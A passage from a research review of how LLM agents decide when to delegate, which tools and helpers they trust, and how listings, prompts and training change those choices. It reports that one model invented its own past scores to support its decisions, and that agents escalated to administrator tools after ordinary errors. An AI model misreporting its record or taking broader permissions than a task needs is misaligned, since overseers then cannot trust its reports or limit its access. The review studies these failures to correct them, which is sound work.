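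The OpenAI models' bias is what one would expect from agents that overestimate their own success. Grok 3's is harder to explain. In one case, it noted that its teammate had answered only 5 of 50 questions correctly and delegated anyway, partly to gather more data on the teammate. It also gave the answer it would have chosen, which matched its answer in the earlier test. Claude Opus 4.1 counted the teammate's score fairly accurately but made up its own score. In different explanations, it said it had got 22%, 36% and 64% of the 50 earlier questions right, and the figure tended to support the decision it then made.

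An agent that knows its own weak spots well may still not know when to delegate, because other models may share them. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models largely agree on which subjects are hard, with only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation specific to a particular model. If the teammate in the example also had a 90% chance on the first half and a 30% chance on the second, delegating the second half would gain nothing. An agent that doubts it can answer a question should therefore delegate it only if the helper is likely to do better.

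### Trust ratings and $100 bets

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) compared models' stated trust in people and algorithms with the bets the models placed. In mid-2024, they asked eight GPT, Claude and Llama models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane and recommending music. On average, every model rated the human higher, by 5 to 31 points.

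For six of the tasks, the models then saw ten past predictions from each source, with the actual outcomes, and had to bet $100 on one source's next prediction. One source was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The algorithm was the more accurate source in half of the trials, so a model that always backed the better source would have split its bets evenly. The models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks, and did so about 70% of the time when predicting students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend.

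Ten predictions are enough evidence to decide such a bet. If one source gets nine right and the other gets five, an agent with no prior opinion should be about 97% sure that the first is better. To bet on the second, it would need to have started with odds of more than 30 to 1 in that source's favour.

Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the chance of a correct bet on a typical task, calculated from their published regressions.

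| Models | Human is the better source | Algorithm is the better source |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller models of 2024 did worse than chance when the human was the better source. When both sources were algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference for either, so the labels probably caused the bias toward algorithms. The newer models mostly followed the record, and their remaining preference for algorithms fell just short of statistical significance. Labels seem to most influence models that can't use the evidence well, much as praise swayed GPT-5.4-nano most when it had trouble comparing the tools' limits.

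The 2024 ratings and bets pointed in opposite directions, but they don't strictly contradict each other. The rating question gave no track record, so the quality of "an algorithm" was unknown. The models may have been repeating common opinion, since their ratings varied across tasks much as people's did in an older study. Small changes in wording also affected trust, which fell when the algorithm was called an "LLM agent" and rose when it was called an expert algorithm.

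By 2026, the models gave the human and the algorithm nearly equal ratings on average, though they rated the algorithm higher more often than they did the human. They now favoured algorithms slightly more in their stated trust than in their bets. A model's general attitude to people or algorithms therefore poorly predicts which one it will rely on once it has seen their results.

### Building a record from nothing

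The models in the betting test received both records, but an agent often has to build a record by trying its helpers. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B passed arithmetic questions to one of two helpers for 50 rounds. One helper was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the prompt showed each helper's record so far. The agents often settled on one helper within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

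An agent that always picks the helper with the higher success rate so far can get stuck with the worse one. If the better helper fails its first question and the other succeeds, the better helper's rate stays at 0% and the agent never picks it again. A standard remedy is to add a bonus to the estimated success rate of whichever helper the agent has tried less.

The mistake does little harm in this test, because using the worse helper throughout gives an average of five fewer correct answers out of 50. The two helpers are also hard to tell apart, since even after 25 tries of each, the worse one would be ahead about one time in five. But the same habit would do much more harm if the gap between the helpers were larger. The models Nakayashiki tested usually picked the better of two tools, but they started with a long log of both.

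### Preference for the maker's own products

When coding agents write a program that calls an AI model, they choose which model to use. *The Quiet Bundling*, a 2026 research post, tested this choice in Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3. In 25 Python tasks, the agents had to add a feature using a software development kit (SDK), the code a company provides for calling its models. When free to choose the SDK, Claude Code used Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and Codex nearly always used OpenAI's.

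The researchers then told each agent that the rival's SDK was faster and better documented, and gave it invented benchmark figures. Codex mostly switched to the rival's SDK, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's 88% of the time.

It isn't clear that Codex reacted better. The figures were false, and in one run Claude Code wrote in its reasoning that they "seem designed to push toward OpenAI". Codex's switch resembles the way agents choose tools, where an unverified claim in a tool's description is enough to get the tool chosen. A fairer test of open-mindedness would use true figures that the agents could check.

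Much of Claude Code's preference came from the software around the model. When the researchers called the same Opus 4.6 directly, without Claude Code's system prompt and list of skills, it chose Anthropic's SDK only 22% of the time, and 16% when told that OpenAI's was better. One of those skills covers Anthropic's SDK, and the model cited it in its reasoning as grounds for using Claude. But the comparison removed everything Claude Code adds, so it can't show how much the skill alone contributed.

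The agents also preferred their makers' models when they appointed judges for tasks such as contract arbitration. When the prompt recommended a rival model, Codex followed the recommendation. Opus 4.6 still appointed its own model 92% of the time in Claude Code, but only 7% of the time when called directly.

### Belief, familiarity or training

An agent might choose its maker's products because it believes they are better, but the evidence for this is mixed. *The Quiet Bundling* also found that neither agent gave meaningfully higher marks to code when told that its own company's model had written it. However, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that company names can strongly affect models' judgments of writing. Labelling Claude's text as Gemini's lowered the text's preference score from 60% to 18%. Neither result settles the question,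 because judging a finished text is a different task from choosing a service.

Familiarity could explain why Opus 4.6, when called directly, preferred OpenAI's SDK, if that SDK is more common in the public code that models learn from. But it can't easily explain why models from different companies tend to prefer their own makers.

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models whose makers had ties to the services on offer with three whose makers had no known ties, to control for the services' general popularity. All the models did the same programming tasks, with a choice of services such as storage or translation. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than the comparison models when it wrote single pieces of code, and 39.2 points more often when it built ten-file projects as an agent. Seven of the models with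 ties built these projects, and all seven favoured their own makers' services to some extent.

The projects ran in a coding program that belongs to none of these companies, so a maker's own software can't explain the preference. Training is a plausible cause, perhaps because makers train their models on more of their own documentation and examples. But the preference doesn't seem to reflect a fixed judgment of quality. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same ten files in a single reply, the share of Google services fell from 79% to 43%, although the services were no worse. Catal and colleagues caution that they didn't measure the reasons for the models' choices.

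None of these studies asked the agents how likely each service was to work or charged more for the service they preferred, so the results can't show whether the agents believed that service was better.

### Matching helpers to model cards

In larger systems, one model, the orchestrator, splits up a task and assigns the parts to other models. Its information about those models usually comes only from short descriptions, often called model cards. The prompt template in *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) describes each candidate with the introduction from its official website, which may be marketing copy.

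*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten orchestrators on 400 tasks. Each could assign work to six cheaper models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using descriptions based on public information. The orchestrators could not do the work themselves, so they had to compare the helpers with one another but not with themselves.

A language-model judge gave each run in the benchmark a delegation score out of 100, which covered the match between helper and model card and the clarity of the roles and instructions. A poor score could mean that the orchestrator chose the wrong model or that it gave the right one a vague task, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an orchestrator picked the best helper for a job.

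A further experiment gives better evidence that information about helpers matters. Gao and colleagues used records of earlier runs to write new model cards describing how each helper had performed. They gave GPT-5.4 these cards along with general workflows and practical tips. Removing the cards lowered its average score on four kinds of task by 2.5 points. Removing the tips lowered it by 1.8 points, and removing the workflows by 1.2. The largest drop from removing the cards was in finding the causes of software failures, where the score fell from 16.4 to 12.6.

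Repeated runs in other parts of the benchmark typically varied by about a point, so the cards probably helped, but perhaps no more than the tips did. The records also came from runs on the same benchmark, so the cards might be less useful for unfamiliar work.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that changing only the brand or family label a helper displays affects which helper an orchestrator chooses for the work. This may be partly reasonable, since a model's family can be a clue to its ability.

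That defence doesn't apply to labels that carry no information. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models wrong answers from other agents, labelled as members of the model's own group or a different one. The groups were based on model family, on being AI or human, or on arbitrary labels. The models went along with wrong answers from their own group more often than with those from outsiders. Agents already repeat many of their sub-agents' errors, and a shared label could make them repeat more.

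## Can better listings and instructions correct the choice?

Most developers who build on a language model cannot retrain it, but they can change the tool listings, the standing instructions and any labels attached to results. Wang argues for starting with the listings. Agents depend on the listing for any tool they have not tried, so some bad choices come from the listing rather than the model. One registry also serves many agents, so a change there helps even those that would ignore a warning in their prompt.

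### Fields instead of sales text

Wang's format experiment paired a tool that was praised in its listing but could not do the job with a plainly described tool that could. For a newsletter to 120 subscribers, for example, the praised tool accepted up to 3 recipients and the plain one up to 500. Wang presented both listings first as ordinary prose, then as labelled fields for the function, the limit and the provider's sales text, and finally as the same fields without the sales text.

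The table shows how often each model picked the tool that could do the job, across four applications with numeric limits. The last row comes from the version of Wang's praise experiment that used the same prose without the praise. The experiment tested GPT-5.4-mini on that version in only two of the four applications.

| Format of the listings | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, with praise for the inadequate tool | 49% | 89% |
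| Fields, one of them holding the praise | 75% | 87% |
| Fields, no praise | 88% | 100% |
| Prose, no praise | 84% | 100% |

For the nano model, the fields added 25.6 points and removing the praise then added another 12.5, but this split depends on the order of the changes. Removing the praise first would have added 35 points, and the fields would then have added only about 3. The model could usually compare 3 and 500 with 120 in a sentence when no praise stood beside the numbers, so the fields helped mainly by weakening the effect of the praise. The mini model gained nothing from the fields alone and 13 points from removing the praise. If only one change to a registry is possible, it should probably be removing the praise.

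Neither change helped with every task. When the task involved a 300 MB file, the nano model picked the adequate tool only 70% of the time even when it chose from fields without praise, perhaps because it still had to compare megabytes with gigabytes. A registry could avoid that problem by stating all limits in the same unit. In web search, where the limits were 5 and 20 results, both models picked the adequate tool 100% of the time.

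Fields are useful only if they are filled in correctly. MCP's optional annotations can state, for example, whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it, but 122 of the 194 working servers with tools in Afsar's random sample had none on any tool. A provider who can no longer write "world-class" can still enter a limit of 500 when the true limit is 3. Wang accepts that registries would have to verify the fields, but did not test how. The change is still an improvement, because a tester can show that a number is false, which is not possible with a claim like "world-class".

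Removing sales text would also change providers' incentives. In Wang's model of competing providers, they no longer benefit from praising their tools once the registry removes the praise and randomises the order of the list. An agent that favours the first tool listed will still do so, but every provider has an equal chance of being first.

### Labels and warnings

A registry could instead keep the sales text and warn the agent about it. In three consumer applications, Wang added a "Sponsored" label to the tool with the sales-heavy description. The share of trials in which a model picked that tool fell by 26 to 34 percentage points for four of the five models, but by only 3 for DeepSeek-V3. A three-star "commercial partner" rating lowered the share by 13 to 42 points for all five. A warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners changed the share only for Claude Sonnet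 4.6, by 12 points.

The label may have worked better than the warning because it identified a particular tool, while the agent had to work out which tools the warning applied to. These results come from Wang's exploratory study, and several effects, including the label's effect on Claude, are no longer statistically significant after allowing for differences between applications.

Even with the label, four of the five models picked the sponsored tool more than half the time. Claude picked it only 34% of the time, although the two tools did the same thing. A label like this shows who paid for the listing but not how well the tool works, so it can replace an unfounded preference for the tool with an unfounded preference against it. Providers also have no reason to add the label themselves.

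### Picking at random from the suitable tools

Blankenstein and colleagues take the final choice away from the agent. A small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and the list of tools and returns only those that can do the job. The program then picks one of these at random and offers the agent only that tool.

The test of the filter used 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools the filter returned, 99.6% were suitable. It found 88.6% of the suitable tools and returned exactly the right set for 69% of requests. It did worst when few tools were suitable. In the 300 requests with two suitable tools, it returned only one of them 137 times. When the filter returns only one tool, the random draw that follows has no effect, and the filter's own preferences determine the choice.

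The method still made tool use much more even. Measured bias fell from 0.34 to 0.11 across tools and from 0.42 to 0.08 across list positions.

An equal share is a sensible goal if the tools are equally good, but the method doesn't test whether they are. Suppose three suitable tools succeed 95%, 80% and 65% of the time. Picking at random gives an average of 80%. That protects users from a provider who has written a persuasive listing for the worst tool, but the success rate is 15 points lower than if they always used the best one. The filter also relies on the listings, so a tool that falsely claims the right function could still be included in the draw, and a provider who listed the same tool under five names might get five chances. Random choice suits a marketplace that wants to treat providers fairly and has no evidence of quality, but it ignores such evidence when the marketplace does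 have it.

### Instructions to use less authority

Cleaner listings do little to stop agents from turning to an administrator tool after a connection error. In the ToolPrivBench study, Yang and colleagues added a "security principle" to the system prompt. They instructed the agent to prefer tools with the minimum necessary permissions, to avoid elevated ones "unless they are strictly required", and to retry a failed tool or try others at the same level before escalating.

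The instruction reduced over-privileged selection in three small Qwen3 models, but its effect weakened once narrow tools had failed, even though the prompt explicitly covers failures. One plausible reason is that the prompt allows broad tools when they are strictly required. An agent that takes a lost connection as proof that the narrow tool doesn't work may conclude that the broad one is now required, and believe it is following the instruction. The prompt has no guidance on how to tell a temporary fault from a tool that cannot do the job. A more precise prompt could list the errors that call for a retry and set a minimum number of attempts, though this would not help an agent that ignores the instruction under pressure to finish.

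An application can enforce the limit itself, by withholding broad tools or by asking a person before one runs. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that 90.8% keep logs but only 37.2% require approval before a tool runs. In most of the rest, the model can call any enabled tool without restriction. Even where approval is required, the person has to notice that a narrower tool would be enough.

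### Instructions to check results

Better choices between tools still leave the agent to judge what a tool returns. In the study of overreliance, Yang and colleagues gave six models one of three extra instructions:

- **Compare** the main claim in the tool's result with prior knowledge and the constraints of the task.
- **Verify** a result that conflicts with prior knowledge by making a different follow-up call that looks for independent counterevidence.
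- **Disclose** any conflict in the answer, with the basis for each claim.

The table gives the six models' average accuracy when the tool's results were correct, and their average adoption rate when the results contained plausible errors.

| Tool and measure | No extra instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, errors adopted | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
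| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, errors adopted | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, errors adopted | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

Comparing reduced errors most in two of the three tests but made the agents less accurate when the tool was right. If every planted error avoided became a correct answer, the trade in web search would be worthwhile only when the share q of wrong results satisfies

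7.8 × q > 3.3 × (1 − q),

which requires about 30% of results to be wrong. Verifying cost no accuracy on average, so it is worth doing at much lower error rates if the extra calls are cheap.

The instruction to compare affected one model very differently from the others. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models' accuracy barely changed. Qwen3-30B also received a planted error in only 204 of 418 runs with this instruction, compared with about nine in ten without it. It had probably stopped searching for many questions and answered from memory, which is a poor way to avoid a search tool's errors. For the other five models, comparing seems to offer a better tradeoff than the averages suggest, at least in web search.

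Verifying also helped unevenly. In the code test, GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, but in the sub-agent test, three of the six models adopted slightly more errors than before. By the same calculation as for the original prompt, GPT-5.4-nano would now do better alone only if the code executor were wrong on more than about 20% of problems, up from about 10%.

These tests probably understate what checking can achieve. Follow-up searches led to the same wrong answer and the sub-agent repeated its summary, so even an agent that followed the instruction perfectly could not have found independent evidence through the tool. Checking might have caught many more errors if the agent had had a second, independent source.

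Yang and colleagues also attached reliability labels to the altered search results and told the agents to consider them. On average, the agents adopted 70.3% of the errors with a "low" label, 74.9% with a "high" label, and 75.4% with no label or instruction. All six models adopted fewer errors with "low" than with "high", so the labels influenced them slightly. Without the instruction, no label had a significant effect.

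The warning left 70% of errors in place, but every altered result in a run carried the same label, so the agents had no better-rated result to prefer. They often did not know the answer themselves, either. The researchers labeled only altered results, so it is unknown how many correct answers a "low" label would cause an agent to reject. In ordinary use, someone would also first have to find out which results deserve a "low" label.

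### Comparing descriptions with code

An advertised capability is easiest to check when the tester can read the tool's code. Shi and colleagues' checker collects a tool's description, its main function, the helper functions called by the main function, and any sensitive operations. It then asks a language model whether the description and code agree and, separately, whether they conflict, because models tend to give the answer that a question's wording suggests. If the two answers contradict each other, the checker uses another prompt to weigh the reasoning behind each.

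The checker looks for undeclared side effects as well as missing functions. In one example, a weather tool also saves the user's city, updates a profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A developer might consider this harmless, but neither the agent nor the user could learn about it from the listing. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries run such checks before admitting a tool.

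A check made when a server is admitted to a registry goes out of date when the server's code changes. Afsar cites a study that followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6% ever rewrote their descriptions. A registry may also be unable to see the code of servers that run only on their providers' machines, and the providers can change it without telling anyone. Such servers made up 49.7% of the official registry by August 2026, up from 42.6% in mid-July.

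Even accurate code may not work. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) describes faults that appear only when a server meets a real client or environment, such as a missing configuration or a reply in a format that the client cannot decode. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) points out that a server may also compile and start normally but misbehave when an agent calls it. Checks of form are even weaker evidence that a tool works. All 2,766 tools on Afsar's working servers had validly written input fields, but this does not show that any of them returns the right answer.

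### Trial tasks and who would run them

Measuring a success rate requires running the tool on tasks with known answers. A small trial can reveal a large exaggeration. Suppose `translate_legal` is listed with a 95% success rate, and a tester rejects that claim if the tool fails three or more of 20 tasks. A tool that truly succeeds 95% of the time would be rejected about 8% of the time, and one that succeeds 75% of the time would pass about 9% of the time. Telling 95% from 90% this reliably would take nearly 200 tasks.

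An agent could run the trial itself, but the trial often costs more than it saves. In the lease example, believing the false 95% cost the agent 0.10 per task. Twenty trial calls at 0.05 each would cost 1.00, which the agent would take ten tasks to recover. The trial is therefore not worthwhile for an agent with one clause to translate, but a registry could test the tool once for thousands of agents.

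Registries are therefore the natural testers, but testing takes a lot of work. Running twenty tasks on each tool from the 195 servers that ran in Afsar's sample would take about 55,000 calls, and the whole registry was growing by about 195 servers a day. Testers would also need accounts for tools that require a login, and dummy data for tools that send emails or delete files. They could reduce the work by first removing dead entries, since *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned. They could also start with the tools that agents use most or that can do the most damage.

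The official MCP registry leaves ratings to others, which could include commercial marketplaces, companies that make agents, or independent testers. A marketplace that earns a fee on each call has some reason to be lenient, and a company that makes agents may sell competing tools. An independent tester has neither conflict but needs funding, preferably from someone other than the providers it rates.

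### How providers could game a record

Published records of a tool's successes would spare everyone from repeating the same trials, but a provider could improve its record without improving its tool. It could tune the tool to known test tasks, answer the tester's calls with a better model, or switch to a cheaper one after passing. If the record came from users' ratings, the provider could make thousands of easy calls from its own accounts and report them as successes. A provider with a bad record could relist the tool under a new name.

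Testers can make each of these harder by replacing the tasks regularly, sending them from ordinary-looking accounts, repeating the trial without notice, and treating a new name as having no record. Requiring payment for each rated call would make fake calls expensive, except for a provider calling its own tool, which would be paying itself. Agents would also rate plausible wrong answers as successes.

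Even an accurate record can mislead if tools receive different work. Suppose tool X succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while tool Y succeeds on 85% and 50%, so X is better at both. If 80% of the tasks agents send to X are hard and 80% of those they send to Y are easy, X's recorded success rate will be 66% and Y's 78%. Choosing at random among suitable tools, as Blankenstein and colleagues propose, would remove this distortion by giving both tools the same mix of tasks. A registry could assign a small share of calls at random to keep its records fair, and let agents use those records to choose tools for the rest.

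Agents would then have to act on the records. In Wang's experiment, a checkable specification was no more persuasive than a superlative, so a verified success rate might have little effect alongside a rival's praise. Nakayashiki's models, however, almost always chose the better of two tools when they had a log of past runs and no misleading lesson in memory. A registry would therefore do better to replace the provider's sales text with the record than to show agents both.

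## Can training correct the beliefs?

Better listings don't correct an agent's estimate of p_self, and most planted errors remained even when agents were told to check results. Developers who can retrain a model therefore have good reason to try doing so.

Some training methods reward a model for stating accurate probabilities of success, while others reward particular behaviour, such as making fewer tool calls or avoiding administrator tools, without measuring what the model believes. A model could learn to use a calculator less because short solutions earned more reward, but still not know which sums it gets wrong. It would then do better on easy sums and worse on hard ones.

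### Rewarding accurate confidence

When reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, a model gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for an answer it was sure of, and does no worse by making a confident mistake than by admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this encourages confident guessing. They had a model state its confidence after each answer, and subtracted a penalty from its reward when the confidence was inaccurate.

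The penalty is the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability of success and the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of a certain kind of task.

| Stated probability | Penalty after a success | Penalty after a failure | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
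| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The agent does best by stating the true rate. In general, if the true rate is q, the average penalty is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part of the average penalty doesn't depend on what the agent states, and the second is zero only when the stated probability p equals the true success rate q. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the agent states q, which makes the penalty a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between p and the outcome is not a proper scoring rule. For the same agent, which succeeds 70% of the time, that penalty averages 0.42 if the agent states 0.70 but only 0.30 if it states 1.00, so using it would reward false certainty.

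A model that gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence avoids the penalty but earns nothing. If a correct answer earns 1, an answer with probability s of being right, stated honestly as s, earns s − s(1 − s) = s² on average. This is above zero whenever s is, and it rises with s, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove a general version of this result and point out that it fails for the logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. Under that penalty, an answer honestly stated at 50% averages 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0%.

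The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 two-step factual questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with several paragraphs of text, but the researchers had often removed some or all of the evidence needed to answer it. The table compares the resulting model with the untrained model and with one they rewarded only for correct answers. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

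| | Untrained | Rewarded for correctness | Rewarded for correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar test sets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six unfamiliar test sets: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Six unfamiliar test sets: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

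The confidence reward barely lowered accuracy and nearly removed the calibration error on the kind of question the model had trained on. On unfamiliar questions it halved the error, but only to 0.21. The rise in AUROC matters more for choosing tools, because lowering every estimate by the same amount could not have produced it. Some of the rise on HotpotQA may come from the model noticing that a paragraph is missing, but that can't explain the similar gain on test sets such as school maths problems.

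This is still some way from correcting a decision to call a tool, because the model had no tools and gave only after-the-fact confidence.

### Predicting the outcome of a whole task

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* extends the method to agents that take many steps. At each step, a Qwen2.5-7B agent wrote its next action and its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the attempt would succeed. In training, it made six attempts at each task, and the outcome of each attempt became the label for every step in it. The agent received a reward for completing the task, plus 1 − (p − outcome)² for its confidence at each step.

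On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, four versions of this reward reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent completed about 20% of tasks both before and after training. Most of the improvement in calibration is less impressive than it looks, because an agent can get a low error here by reporting low confidence at every step. Failed attempts run longer, so only about 6% of all steps belonged to a successful attempt. Training lowered the agent's average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that reported 6% at every step would have had almost no calibration error, but its reports would not have helped a user tell which attempts were likely to succeed.

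Ranking also improved, but less. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a control agent that earned no reward for accurate confidence. Among attempts at the same task, however, training produced no detectable gain, so the agent had mainly become better at recognising which tasks were hard for it.

The reward helps to explain this. If all six attempts at a task fail, the reward favours lower confidence at every step, including the first, which teaches the agent that the task is hard. Only a task with both successes and failures can teach it what a failing attempt looks like, and such tasks were scarce. The untrained agent had mixed results on just 20 of 128 test tasks. This scarcity also weakens the test of whether the agent got better at telling successful and failed attempts at the same task apart, so a small gain could have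 gone unnoticed.

In one check before training, the agent put its chance of success at exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks, and began to tell them apart only after seeing how the environment responded. After training, it ranked them somewhat better than chance from the first step. This helps in deciding whether to hand a task over before starting, but not in deciding whether to abandon an attempt that has gone wrong. Even the handover decision improved little if the agent could take a few steps first. If a user had let it finish only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, its success rate on them would have been 36% without the training and 35% to 36% with it.

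In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent's success rate rose from 15% to 26% after training. Training also seemed to help the agent tell successful attempts at a game from failed attempts at the same game in the first few steps, but the evidence for this is thin. The trained agent's AUROC on this task was only 0.51 over the first three steps, where 0.5 is chance, and the experiment could not separate the effect of the confidence reward from the effect of learning to write the confidence in the right format.

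The live test on WebShop, a simulated online shop, was inconclusive. The agent succeeded in 0.9% of attempts before training and 1.6% after, and at most three test tasks had both a success and a failure. Training on recorded WebShop runs raised the AUROC from 0.46 to 0.85, but a formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.80.

### Teaching agents when to call a tool

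Other researchers directly train the decision to call a tool. Qian and colleagues built the training data for *SMART* from maths problems, questions about slow- and fast-changing facts, and vague requests that require asking the user for details. Every question included some parts that language models can usually handle and some that they usually can't.

1. GPT-4o split each question into smaller steps.
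2. Guided by the known answers, it labelled each step as needing a tool or not. The researchers discarded questions whose steps all had the same label.
3. It worked through the steps in order. Where the label called for a tool, it ran code, searched the web or asked the user, and added the result.
4. It wrote a reason for each choice, such as that the model already knows who runs Apple but must look up the company's newest chip.

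People checked 5% of the output from each stage and approved more than 95% of what they checked. The researchers then trained five Llama and Mistral models to continue these worked solutions. Tool calls fell by an average of 24% and performance rose by 37%. Most of the improvement came from the vague requests, where four of the five models asked the user more questions after training. On maths, Llama 3.1 8B's tool calls fell from 1.9 to 0.9 per problem and its accuracy rose from 51% to 55%, but Mistral Small's accuracy fell from 76% to 70%.

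Llama 3.1 8B also made fewer calls on test sets it had not trained on. On GSM8K, its calls fell from 2.5 to 0.8 per problem with no loss of accuracy, and its overuse rate fell from 66% to 38%. But the overuse rate hardly moved (35.6% to 35.2%) on the maths problems that resembled its training data. On those problems, the model made fewer calls per problem but still called a tool at least once on about as many problems it could solve alone. One reason may be that all five models learned from the same labels, in which GPT-4o marked what language models in general find hard rather than what each of these models could do.

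Zeng and colleagues instead trained each model on its own attempts. They had it attempt problems from the GSM8K training set 1,024 times each, then paired solutions that used at most one tool call with solutions to the same problem that used many. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Suppose a model gives the preferred response 10% of the time and the rejected one 40%. If training moves both to 20%, the preferred response has become more likely relative to the rejected one by a factor of four. The method keeps increasing this factor, but less strongly as it grows.

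For ReTool-32B, which had already learned to use code through reinforcement learning, tool calls fell by 82.8% and accuracy rose by 3%. Qwen3-8B had less tool use to cut, and its calls fell by 22.7% while its accuracy rose by 1%. ReTool-32B's calls fell mostly where they were least useful, from 2.5 to 0.5 per problem on GSM8K, compared with 3.1 to 2.5 on the much harder AIME 2025. We would expect this pattern from a model that had learned the limits of its own ability.

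It is also what one would expect from a model that had learned to make fewer calls on problems that look like GSM8K. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 43% to 33% as it made fewer calls, which might mean it was calling too rarely. But that set has only 30 problems, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose.

### Training agents to use less authority

For over-privileged choices, Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 models on scenarios built like those in ToolPrivBench but separate from them. The models first imitated 1,994 example runs, in which a larger model compared the tools' access and distinguished temporary errors from real limits. They then practised on 1,199 further requests with the following rewards, apart from small adjustments for length and efficiency:

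| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completed the task with narrow tools only | 1 |
| Used a broad tool after trying every narrow one | 0.3 |
| Used a broad tool with a narrow one untried | −1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

Training reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged selection from 64.9% to 27.0%, a larger drop than the security instruction produced. After the same training, the rate was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of that model that reasons before acting. In the publishing-system case, where the original Qwen3-4B had turned to an administrator override after an error, the trained model submitted an ordinary correction request, got a timeout, tried again and succeeded.

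Training barely reduced the models' general ability. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 81.6 to 81.3 on a broad knowledge test and from 96.0 to 95.0 on GSM8K. Its score stayed about the same on MetaTool, a test of choosing tools. The largest drop was Qwen3-4B's on MetaTool, from 79.4 to 76.1.

However, first calls failed in the same pattern in the practice scenarios as in the test, so a model could score well by learning to retry without getting better at judging tools. The model was also never given a task that required a broad tool. Yang and colleagues therefore show that training can make agents more persistent, but not that the agents would stop retrying when they should.

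### Training agents to resist wrong results

Training has helped least with agents that accept a tool's errors. In the overreliance study, Yang and colleagues used three methods to train three models with synthetic search results, then tested them on the original search questions. The first method had the models imitate successful runs, including some in which an agent resisted a false result. The second used preference optimisation to favour resisting false results. The third used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, whether or not the search results were sound.

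| Model | Measure | Before training | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Errors adopted | 83.1% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | Accuracy, sound results | 92.8% | 90.7% | 91.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Errors adopted | 68.8% | 78.6% | 67.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Accuracy, sound results | 94.5% | 85.6% | 93.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Errors adopted | 67.2% | 71.6% | 66.1% | 68.1% |
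| Gemma-4-31B | Accuracy, sound results | 95.5% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

Only preference training reduced the adoption of errors in all three models, by less than 5 points in each. Training models to imitate agents that resisted errors made two of the three adopt more errors. A model that doesn't know the answer may learn little from such examples, since it cannot tell which results the agent was right to reject.

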